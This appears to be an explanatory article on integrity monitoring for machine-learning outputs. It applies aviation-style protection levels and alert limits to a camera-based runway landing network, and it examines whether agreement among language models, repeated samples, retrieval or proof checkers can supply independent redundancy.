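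The benefit of a stricter threshold depends on the model and the questions. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the accuracy-trained Llama-3.1-8B with a probe answered 92% of TriviaQA questions and got 12% of those answers wrong. A stricter threshold reduced the answer rate to 74% and halved the selective risk to 6%. With Qwen3-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, reducing the answer rate from 50% to 17% lowered the selective risk only from 33% to 19%.

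## Has a protection level been computed for a neural network?

A protection level has been computed for a neural network, but so far only in simulation. The network helps land an aircraft by finding the corners of the runway in a camera image. The aircraft's position is then calculated from those corners using geometry. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) derives a protection level for that position by treating each corner much as RAIM treats a satellite that might be faulty. The researchers work at Stanford University and at A³, an Airbus company, and received feedback from Juan Blanch and Todd Walter, two designers of ARAIM's reference algorithm.

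### From a picture to a position

Camera-based landing would serve as a backup when GPS or the radio beams of an instrument landing system fail. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes it as a sequence of steps. One network finds the runway, and the system crops the image around it. A second network predicts the pixel coordinates of the runway's corners. A solver then searches for the position and orientation from which a camera would see the corners at those coordinates.

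The solver needs the true location of each corner, which the airport's survey provides. Each corner gives two measurements, one horizontal and one vertical, so four corners give eight. The six unknowns are three position coordinates and three angles, which leaves two spare measurements, as many as a receiver has with six satellites.

The solver also needs to know how noisy each measurement is. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to output a standard deviation σ with every coordinate. If e is the error of a coordinate, the usual training penalty for this purpose is:

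ln σ + e² / (2σ²)

The first term discourages a large σ and the second discourages a σ that is small compared with the error, so the network does best when σ matches its typical error on similar images.

They used 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation, all from the entirely synthetic training part of LARD, a public collection of runway images. The mean error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the network. The network they examined further gave standard deviations that were slightly too small, and they suggest raising them by about 20% for safety-critical use. The penalty as printed gives the logarithm twice its proper weight, which would by itself make σ about 30% too small. Unless that is a misprint, it may explain the overconfidence.

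### Checking the corners against the runway's shape

A network can also be confidently wrong, especially on images unlike its training data. Valentin and colleagues therefore adapted the residual test from RAIM. A residual here is the difference between a corner's predicted coordinate and the coordinate it should have from the computed position and orientation. The rest of the test is the same as for satellites, with two degrees of freedom. (The printed algorithm has the final comparison the wrong way round and would reject the good images.)

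With four corners, one of the two spare measurements tests whether the points could be the corners of a rectangle, and the other tests whether that rectangle has the runway's proportions.

In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close but placed the near end correctly. No camera position fits both predictions, so the residuals were large and the check rejected the prediction. Valentin and colleagues then shifted the far end by the same distance in all the validation images, and the statistics were clearly separate from the normal ones. They tested only this kind and size of fault.

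### The largest error the check could miss

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues calculate how much harm an undetected fault could do. Their method has four steps:

1. List the fault hypotheses. Each one names a set of corners whose predictions are wrong in a way that ordinary noise does not explain. With four corners, the method can monitor only single faults, because a position and orientation need at least three good corners.
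2. For each hypothesis, find the worst direction in which the faulty point could move. This is the direction with the largest slope g, the shift in position divided by the shift in the residual.
3. Find the largest fault that the check is likely to miss. Its effect on the residual is λ.
4. Add a margin for ordinary noise, which is a multiple k of the position's standard deviation σₚ.

The protection level for one direction, such as distance along the runway, is then:

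PL = (largest g) × λ + k × σₚ

Satellite receivers that use solution separation add up the risks of all the fault modes. Here, half of the risk budget goes to ordinary noise and half to faults. With a total budget of 10⁻⁵ and a fault prior of 10⁻⁴ for each of four corners, the share for faults is 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the combined probability of a single fault is 4 × 10⁻⁴. The check is therefore allowed to miss a fault of size λ in 1.25% of cases. The false-alert allowance, also 10⁻⁵, puts the threshold at 4.8 standard deviations, which makes λ about 7.

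### What the simulation found

The simulated runway is 50 metres wide and 3 km long. The camera is 1 km from the near end at a height of 150 metres, and every pixel coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. With four corners, the protection level along the runway is more than 400 metres.

Ordinary noise accounts for only about 17 metres of this. The rest comes from the weak check on the near corners. The solver estimates distance mainly from the apparent width of the near end, which is about 370 pixels. The far end is four times as far away, so its apparent width is 16 times less sensitive to the camera's distance and provides little check on the near end. If a near corner were about 160 pixels out of place, the estimate would move by more than 400 metres, and the check would still miss the error about once in 80 times.

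Adding points along the runway's edges lowers the protection level to about 32 metres with 20 points and below 26 metres with 30, within the 40-metre horizontal alert limit for LPV-200. However, the permitted risk in the simulation is 50 times that of LPV-200. The extra points also have to be recognisable. The simulation gives every point 1-pixel noise in both directions, but nothing on a plain painted edge marks how far along the line a point lies.

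One pixel may also be too low an estimate of the noise. The network of Valentin and colleagues works on a crop of 224 × 224 pixels, and the system shrinks the image until the runway fits. In the simulated view the runway is more than 800 pixels tall, so the image would have to shrink by a factor of at least four. If their errors are measured in the crop, as seems likely, 1 pixel there equals 4 pixels in the original image. Protection levels grow in proportion to the noise, so the protection level would rise from 26 metres to about 100.

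Taking the aircraft's orientation from other instruments, such as inertial sensors, also reduces the protection level. When the aircraft is nearly head-on to the runway, moving forward and pitching the nose change the image in almost the same way, so they are hard to distinguish from the image alone. The table shows the protection levels with four corners at 2 km.

| Direction | Camera estimates position and orientation | Other instruments supply the orientation |
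|---|---|---|
| Along the runway | over 700 m | below 140 m |
| Sideways and vertical | 24–52 m | about 2.5 m and 6 m |

The second column treats the supplied orientation as exact, but an error of 0.1 degrees would shift every corner by about 13 pixels in the same direction.

The method also uses a linear approximation of perspective around the estimated position. This works well for satellites because they are some 20,000 km away. But a 400-metre error considerably changes the view of a runway 1 km away, so the largest protection levels are only approximate.

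### An assumed fault rate

The prior fault probability of 10⁻⁴ per corner is a placeholder. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues state that no calibrated fault model exists for a network's keypoints (the points it locates in an image), as one does for satellites. They assume the same fault rate for every keypoint and leave measuring it to future work. The LARD validation images contain 5,044 corners. Even if the network had made no faults on them and each corner counted as an independent trial, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate would be about 6 × 10⁻⁴, six times the assumed value.

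As with satellites, a larger prior for single faults widens the protection level only slightly. Pairs cost more, because with only four corners the system cannot monitor them and must subtract their whole probability from the budget. If corners fail independently, the cost is:

| Fault prior per corner | Probability of two or more faults | Share of a 10⁻⁵ budget | Share of a 10⁻⁷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
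| 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10⁻³ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 60% | 60 times the budget |
| 10⁻² | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 60 times the budget | 6,000 times the budget |

At the assumed prior, pairs of faults are negligible in the simulation but would use more than half of an aviation-like budget of 10⁻⁷. At a prior of 2 × 10⁻⁴, pairs would exceed that budget, and no finite protection level would exist. Using five or more points solves this problem by allowing the system to monitor pairs, but adding points also makes pairs more common. With 30 points, the probability of at least two faults is 4.3 × 10⁻⁶, so a system with a 10⁻⁷ budget would have to monitor pairs.

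The fault rate also depends on which errors count as noise, and the method counts any error that does not fit the normal distribution as a fault. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, studied networks that locate body joints in photographs and found more large errors than a normal distribution would produce. The stated coverage of their error regions differed from the actual coverage by an average of about 6 percentage points with a normal distribution and less than 1 point with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails.

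They trace part of this to the training penalty, which hardly increases once an error is large, so training does little to correct the network's worst mistakes. The penalty that Valentin and colleagues used does not level off, and their errors fitted a normal distribution well. But their comparison mostly tests the middle of the distribution, while the protection level depends on errors beyond four standard deviations. A developer could raise σ until fewer errors count as faults, but this would increase the protection level proportionally.

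### One mistake that moves several corners

The assumption that corners fail independently is harder to defend than the assumed fault rate. In the 184-metre example, the network misplaced both corners at the far end of the runway, which Valentin and colleagues call a common failure mode. The protection level calculation assigns a probability of 10⁻⁸ to a simultaneous fault in any particular pair of corners. The check happened to catch this fault because it changed the runway's proportions, but a pair of corners can also move in ways that leave no residual.

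The networks that Klushyn and colleagues tested made the same kind of mistake with people. They often confused the left and right legs, which displaced knees and ankles together.

A network that picks the wrong runway would misplace all four corners. Suppose an airport has two parallel runways of the same size, 400 metres apart. From the correct approach path, the wrong runway looks exactly as the right one would from 400 metres to the side. The estimated position is then 400 metres off, but every residual is normal. Supplying the orientation from other instruments does not help. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect a fault if the pixel errors are perfectly correlated.

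If such a common fault happened on one approach in a million, it would use a tenth of the 10⁻⁵ budget but exceed a 10⁻⁷ budget tenfold. A satellite position would expose the mistake, but the camera is supposed to work when satellite navigation does not. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes examining the network's internal workings as well, since geometric checks cover only its outputs.

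In *Beyond Dead Reckoning*, a proposal for locating vehicles in road tunnels, Saad Saoud, Rakha and colleagues (2026) suggest calling a bound at this stage a "candidate" until experiments have established its coverage and integrity risk. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues likewise say that operational use requires bounding the network's fault rate and validating its uncertainties, and they plan tests on real runway images.

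### Bounds learned from data

Other researchers avoid assumed fault rates by learning the bound from recorded or simulated errors. An early example, for cars, is Gupta and Gao's *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (2021). Their network compares a camera image with a three-dimensional map and estimates how far the assumed position is from the true one. They ran it from 24 nearby starting positions with known offsets between them, so each run gives another estimate of the same error. A wide spread among the estimates produces a large protection level.

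They set the permitted risk at 1% and tested the method on a drive through Karlsruhe that the network had not seen in training. The true error exceeded the protection level in about 1% of cases or fewer, compared with up to 5% when they used only the network's own uncertainty estimate. In cases where the protection level covered the true error and was within the alert limit, it was larger than the error by an average of 0.38 metres vertically, 0.49 metres sideways and 0.77 metres along the road.

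False alarms were frequent, at reported rates of 0.14 to 0.47, although Gupta and Gao's formula gives neither the share of good positions rejected nor the share of alarms that were false. When the permitted risk was set below 1%, either the failure rate did not fall accordingly or the bounds and false alarms grew sharply. The test positions were all within about 2 metres of the truth, so the test included no gross faults. The 24 estimates can share an error because they all come from one network and one image.

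Conformal prediction has a firmer guarantee but meets the same obstacle at small failure rates. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied it to the first stage of the landing chain, which crops the image around the runway. The crop has to contain the whole runway so that the next network receives all the corners. The researchers measured how far each side of the predicted box fell short on calibration images and widened new boxes accordingly, giving each side a quarter of the permitted failure rate.

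With a 70% target, the widened boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases. Widening added 7 to 12 pixels per side on average. Two detectors rose from about 1% to between 53% and 57% on a score that counts a detection as correct only if the box also contains the whole runway. A 70% target permits a 30% failure rate, which is far from aviation practice. With the permitted failure rate split over four sides, a rate of 10⁻⁵ would need about 400,000 calibration images just to produce a finite box. The guarantee also applies to the box, not to the aircraft's position.

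A conformal method can also include a time to alert. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, wanted to warn test pilots at least 0.25 seconds before the aircraft's sideways acceleration reached half that of gravity. They simulated a rudder manoeuvre with randomly varied aircraft properties until they had 50 unsafe runs. A linear model uses the latest measurements to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead. The monitor raises an alert if the predicted state is close enough to states from the unsafe runs.

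Unlike the residual test, which limits false warnings, this method limits missed ones, because its calibration cases are all unsafe. Feldman and colleagues repeated the calibration with ten sets of simulated runs and tested the monitors on 500 other runs. The share of unsafe runs without a timely alert stayed below the chosen limit. With 50 unsafe runs for calibration, that limit cannot be lower than 1 in 51, or about 2%, unless the monitor always raises an alert. A quarter of a second is also roughly a human reaction time, so it leaves a pilot little time to act.

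### Why a runway suits the method

These learned bounds work with failure rates of a few per cent or more because their designers have to observe failures, or at least enough cases in which failures could have occurred. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues reach 10⁻⁵ by multiplying a small prior probability of a fault by a small probability of missing it. They can get the second probability from geometry because of three features of the landing problem.

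The runway has a known, rigid shape, and its corners supply more measurements than there are unknowns, so a single wrong corner generally conflicts with the others. The error is a distance, so engineers can compare it with an alert limit and measure it in test flights using a more accurate navigation system.

None of this depends on how the network works. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues treat it as an instrument whose readings have a stated noise level, and the redundancy comes from the surveyed runway. Valentin and colleagues expect the check to work for other models whose outputs must satisfy known constraints. A network that outputs a single label, such as "runway" or "no runway", provides no redundant measurements, so there is no residual to test.

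## Can agreeing AI models replace redundant satellites?

RAIM depends on satellites mostly failing independently and on geometry determining how their pseudoranges must fit together. A language model's answer is a single output with neither property, so a developer who wants a consistency check has to get redundancy from more samples from the same model, answers from other models, or an outside check such as a retrieved document, a software tool or a proof checker.

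Comparing models' answers would be a cruder check than comparing pseudoranges, even if the models' errors were independent. A receiver can bound the error that its test might miss, but written answers usually just match or differ, so comparing them doesn't limit how large a missed mistake could be.

### Repeated samples of one model

Self-consistency means asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness, and taking the most common answer. It tends to raise accuracy because random errors differ from one answer to the next, but an error the model learned in training can appear in every answer.

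*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that students had collected from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate, but its samples agreed less often. These are old models, and GPT-4.1 was not instructed to reason step by step. With that instruction, the error rate among GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%.

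Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, found the same problem with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset. The model gave the same answer in all eight samples on 746 questions (59%), and 100 of those answers were wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

### A jury of different models

Models from different companies might make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) argues for using such models together, in a panel of four: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model solves a problem once, without seeing the others' work.

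In the main experiment, Qwen3 produced 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and Liu compared several methods for picking a correct one. Self-consistency picked the most common answer among the 12. The jury picked the candidate that matched the most answers from the other three models. In a second experiment, all four models answered directly, and Liu recorded how often they were unanimous and how often a unanimous answer was wrong. The table shows the results of both experiments on seven benchmarks, five of them mathematical.

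| Benchmark | Correct with self-consistency | Correct with the jury | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that were wrong | Unanimous and wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 85.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| GSM8K | 96.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
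| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 72.6% | 53.4% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| GPQA | 33.3% | 35.9% | 13.1% | 23.1% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.0% | 29.8% | 14.3% |

The jury did better than self-consistency on every test, though its lead on GPQA was small enough to be due to chance. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it picked a correct candidate whenever there was one. Asking one model to score the candidates from 0 to 10 mostly did worse than self-consistency.

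Part of the jury's lead could come from including stronger models, so Liu also compared panels of different models with repeated samples of each model, at the same average accuracy. The panels did 12 to 17 percentage points better on AIME 2024, but the difference almost disappeared on AIME 2025 and GPQA. Even on AIME 2024, agreement among repeated samples predicted which answers were right better than agreement within the panel did. A jury can therefore choose better answers without providing a better signal of when to abstain.

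Liu measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated, where 0 means that one model's error does not affect the chance of another's and 1 means that the models always fail on the same questions. The average was 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 for models from different companies. Using models from different companies therefore removes only a modest part of the dependence.

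### The shared-error floor

The last column of the table gives what Liu calls the shared-error floor, the rate at which all the models agree on one wrong answer. No agreement threshold can catch these errors. The floor is a joint error rate, counted over all questions, so it can look reassuring when the panel answers few of them. On GPQA it is 3%, but the panel was unanimous on only 26 of 198 questions and wrong on 6 of those.

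The floor of zero on AIME comes from only 60 problems, so the true rate could be as high as about 5%. The 0.4% floor on MATH-500 is stronger evidence that shared errors are rare on competition mathematics, although OlympiadBench, also a mathematics benchmark, has a floor of 4%.

Liu inspected the six shared errors on GPQA. Two were correct answers that the automatic grader had rejected because of their wording. In a third, all four models set up a problem about a particle accelerator the same way and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. The panel's overall accuracy of 37% on GPQA and 46% on MMLU-Pro is surprisingly low for these models, so grading mistakes may have inflated the MMLU-Pro floor too. Liu attributes that floor to the multiple-choice format, in which wrong answers often coincide.

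Liu also derives a formula for the floor:

floor = sᴹ × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)], with k = 1/ρ − 1

Here M is the number of models, a is their average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and s is the probability that a wrong answer is the one the models share. The product of the terms in square brackets is the probability that all M models are wrong. These terms come from a statistical model in which questions vary in difficulty, so one model's error makes it more likely that the question is hard and that the next model will fail too.

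Suppose four models are each 90% accurate, their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and s is 0.5:

1. k = 1/0.3 − 1 = 2.33.
2. The probability that all four are wrong is 0.1 × 0.37 × 0.515 × 0.606 = 0.0116. The first model is wrong on 10% of questions. When it is wrong, the second is wrong 37% of the time, and the figure keeps rising.
3. The probability that four wrong answers are all the shared one is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625.
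4. The floor is 0.0116 × 0.0625, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴.

If their errors were independent, all four models would be wrong with probability 0.1⁴, and the floor would be about 6 × 10⁻⁶. The correlation makes shared errors more than 100 times as frequent, and it would take nine such models to match four independent ones. With Liu's measured correlation of 0.47, the floor for four models would be 1.7 × 10⁻³.

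The formula treats s as the same for every question, so it can underestimate the floor. If half of all questions had one irresistible wrong answer and the other half had none, s would still average 0.5, but the floor would be eight times higher. On OlympiadBench, the formula predicted 0.5% and Liu measured 4.0%. A refined version that allows for several popular wrong answers predicted 2.2%, and was much closer on GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

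The whole floor would have to be included in the risk budget when calculating a protection level, as is the probability of a simultaneous failure of all constellations in use. Even the MATH-500 floor is 400 times the prior probability that ARAIM's designers used for a fault in a single constellation.

### How alike the models' errors are

Larger comparisons also show shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong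 answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two models also appear to share an error when both give the right answer but the answer key is wrong, which would happen most often with the most accurate models. Both effects probably explain part of the agreement.

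Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, examined models acting as judges, which choose the better of two responses. They convert the average correlation ρ between n judges into an effective number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21, so their votes contained about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent votes. This figure does not measure how accurate the majority vote is.

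Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91% to 93% of the time on the RewardBench dataset. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the open-weight judges were right only 66% of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Similarly, a satellite with noisy measurements provides only a weak check on the others.

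A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model in the panel. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The best model got 90.5% right, and the majority vote got 84.3%. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. The least accurate model scored only 57.7%, but weak models alone do not explain the result. If 15 models with the panel's average accuracy of 75% had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

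At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively knew the answers. The figure is weak evidence of that, because at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. Some shared failures came from the questions themselves. Several of the hardest referred to a document the models did not have, and one had a faulty answer option.

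### Programs written separately

Software engineers tested the same idea long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a majority vote among the outputs is meant to hide any one program's faults. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the classic experiment, in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

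All but four of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these. Supporters of the technique criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it.

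*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Five agent systems, using models from several companies and three programming languages, produced 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent.

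Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, which accounts for 218 of the average of 387. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and a vote that included any two of them failed on all 419. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

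In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested twelve models on a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. That figure fell below 30% when the same model wrote all the programs.

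### Checks from outside the model

Redundancy can also come from information that a model did not produce. Douven (2026) notes in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that one forecasting system came close to the accuracy of a human crowd by searching the web, not by combining several forecasts.

Wang and colleagues tested retrieval as a check on unanimous medical answers. They had the model write search queries for evidence against its own answer, retrieved the documents, and asked for all eight answers again. Across their tests, the new evidence overturned 14% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. Even at the best of these rates, withholding the overturned answers would lower the error rate among the 746 unanimous MedQA answers only from 13.4% to about 10.5%. They also checked whether the eight explanations supported one another. With both checks, the system answered 55%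 of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong.

The documents may be independent of the model, but the same model writes the queries and interprets what it finds. Retrieval is more useful when the model lacks a fact, such as a court ruling from after its training. Even then, it is not reliable by itself. Manrique and colleagues cite a study which found that commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents still answered 17% to 33% of questions incorrectly.

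A software tool can do part of the work. A calculator prevents arithmetic errors, but in the accelerator problem it would have correctly calculated 2,500 revolutions from the wrong setup. Running a program on test inputs checks the whole result if someone knows the right outputs, but it can miss errors on inputs nobody tried. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, which is how the programs with the circle mistake passed.

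A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic, regardless of how the model found the proof. Even if a hundred models share a misconception, the checker will reject an invalid step unless it has a bug. But if the model misreads a question when translating it into a formal statement, the checker may still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

A proof checker comes closest to an independent satellite, provided a person has verified the statement being proved. Its faults have different causes from the model's, and logic determines whether a proof is valid, as geometry determines whether pseudoranges are consistent. Tests with known results come next, but they cover only the cases tried. Retrieved documents are a weaker substitute because the model has to find and interpret them. Models from different companies are more like satellites in one constellation,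 with some separate faults and many common ones. Sampling one model repeatedly is like measuring the same satellite again, which averages out the noise but leaves the fault in place. No proof or test can settle most factual questions, so developers have to rely on retrieval and panels of models, whose shared errors are frequent enough to show up in benchmarks of a few hundred questions.

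## What would an alert limit and an alarm be for an AI answer?

Even with a reliable check on an AI model's answers, someone must decide how serious an error has to be before the system withholds an answer. In aviation, each type of operation has an alert limit, such as 35 metres vertically for LPV-200, and engineers can compare any vertical error with it. Errors in a text have no common unit. Counting changed characters would not measure severity, because changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" adds only one character and may kill a patient, while rewording a whole paragraph may change nothing important.

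When the answer is a number, the alert limit can still be a maximum distance from the correct value, chosen to suit how the answer will be used. For example, a pharmacist could decide that a calculated dose must be within 5% of the correct one. For other answers, researchers have tried weighting errors by severity, listing in advance the mistakes that would be unacceptable in a particular use, and limiting how many false claims an answer may contain.

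### Weighting errors by severity

Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, asked 40 air traffic controllers how serious it would be to miss or misread each part of an instruction to a pilot. They turned the ratings into weights, including 1 for the altitude, the runway or the aircraft's call sign, 0.4 for the speed, and 0.2 for the name of the controller to contact next.

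In an ordinary weighted average, several harmless items that a model gets right can make up for a dangerous one that it gets wrong. Chang and colleagues therefore used a geometric mean:

score = exp[Σ wᵢ ln(mᵢ + 0.00001) / Σ wᵢ]

Here wᵢ is the weight of item i, and mᵢ is 1 if the model extracted the item correctly and 0 otherwise. A single error on a heavily weighted item brings the geometric score close to zero. When a model turned "descend flight level 240" into 250, which is 1,000 feet too high, the weighted average was still 0.68, but the geometric score was 0.02. For an error that sent the pilot to the wrong controller, the weighted average was 0.92 and the geometric score was 0.39.

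On 200 outputs, the geometric score had a correlation of 0.68 with controllers' ratings of acceptability, compared with 0.44 for a standard measure that weights every item equally. The geometric score is a better guide to severity, but it cannot be used to set an alert limit, because it depends on a small constant in the formula and ignores the size of an altitude error. If the constant were 0.01 instead of 0.00001, the altitude error would score about 0.23, and the score is the same whether the altitude is wrong by 1,000 feet or 10,000.

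Weighting errors by severity can change how much a system is able to answer. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) examines models that answer questions about medical images, and gives errors on the most consequential questions nine times the weight of errors on the least consequential. With a permitted error rate of 20%, the weighting roughly halved the share of the weighted workload that the models could answer on one dataset, even with a perfectly chosen threshold. On another dataset, the share rose slightly. The effect presumably depends on whether a model's errors are concentrated in the most consequential questions.

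### Listing the intolerable mistakes

A wrong date costs a quiz player one point, but the same mistake in a patient's record could lead to the wrong treatment. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, let the use determine which errors count. Before calibration, the developers list the severe conditions and the actions that would be harmful for them. For photographs of skin lesions, the severe conditions are melanoma and squamous-cell carcinoma, and the harmful action is routine follow-up. The requirement is:

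P(harmful action, given a severe condition) ≤ δ

The list of harmful actions acts as the alert limit because it separates tolerable errors from intolerable ones independently of the model. The permitted rate δ corresponds to the permitted integrity risk. Five clinicians endorsed 1%, 2% and 5% as reference values for δ.

Li and Yu's method adds a penalty for harmful actions when it chooses what to recommend. On chest X-rays, this reduced the share of severe cases with a harmful recommendation from 4.68% to 0.54%. The average loss from the recommendations, on a scale the researchers set with clinicians, rose from 0.39 to 1.18. Always recommending the safe action would have given an average loss of 2.94.

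At a 5% limit, X-rays and skin lesions as a whole passed the statistical test, but no dataset passed at 1%. The test data included only 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma. None led to a harmful recommendation, but the upper bound on the harmful rate was still 21.6% because the method compares many policies and divides its error allowance among them. Even for a single policy, the 95% upper bound would be about 7%. Li and Yu therefore issue no certificate for that cancer. With the error allowance divided the same way, certifying a 1% limit would take about 1,000 severe cases with no harmful recommendations.

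### Conformal factuality

These methods need a fixed list of items or actions, but a language model can write anything. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the closest counterpart to a protection level for free text. Its method fixes the permitted failure rate and makes the answer less specific until it meets that rate. The paper treats a statement as the set of all more specific statements that would make it true. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" covers every town in Kentucky, and "Lincoln was born in the United States" covers many more towns, much as a wider error bound covers more positions.

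In practice, their system removes claims:

1. A language model answers n calibration questions and splits each answer into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score, such as the number of times it appears in five further answers to the same question.
3. People mark each claim as true or false. For each answer, the developer records the highest score of any false claim, since the cut-off must be at least that high to remove all of them.
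4. The developer sorts these n values and takes the k-th smallest as the cut-off, with k chosen as in split conformal prediction. From a new answer, the system keeps only the claims that score above the cut-off.

By the same ranking argument, at least a fraction 1 − α of the filtered answers will contain no false claim, on average over calibration sets.

Suppose there are 19 calibration answers, with an 18th smallest value of 0.80 and a largest value of 0.95. A model then writes five claims about Marie Curie. The last claim is false, since she moved to Paris in 1891. The scores are invented for this example.

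| Claim | Score | Less specific version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a scientist | 0.99 | not needed | |
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 0.93 | not needed | |
| She was born in Warsaw | 0.90 | not needed | |
| She discovered polonium in 1898 | 0.74 | She discovered polonium | 0.92 |
| She moved to Paris in 1893 | 0.61 | She moved to Paris in the 1890s | 0.88 |

For a 90% target, k is 18 and the cut-off is 0.80. The system keeps the first three claims and drops the other two, one of which is true. For a 95% target, the cut-off is 0.95 and the system keeps only the first claim. For a 99% target, no cut-off is high enough, so the system drops every claim, just as a receiver withholds its position when it cannot support a finite bound.

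If the system makes uncertain claims more general instead of deleting them, it keeps all five in some form at the 90% target. The guarantee holds only if the calibration answers are generalised in the same way, which could change the cut-off.

The example also suggests that an alert limit for text could be the least specific answer that the user can still act on. "In the 1890s" is good enough for a short biography but useless to someone who asked for the year, so the system should abstain on that question. Likewise, "a small dose" may be true, but a nurse cannot administer a dose without knowing the amount.

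### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal factuality counts every false claim equally, whether it concerns a date or a drug dose. But its proof works for any yes-or-no definition of an acceptable claim. A developer could therefore count only the dangerous false claims during calibration, and the guarantee would then cover only those.

Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a version that tolerates a fixed share of false claims in each answer, but it helped little. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for models that process images and text, limits the average share of false claims per answer. Neither limit accounts for severity, so a tolerated share of 5% permits one false claim in an answer with 20 claims, even if that claim is the dose.

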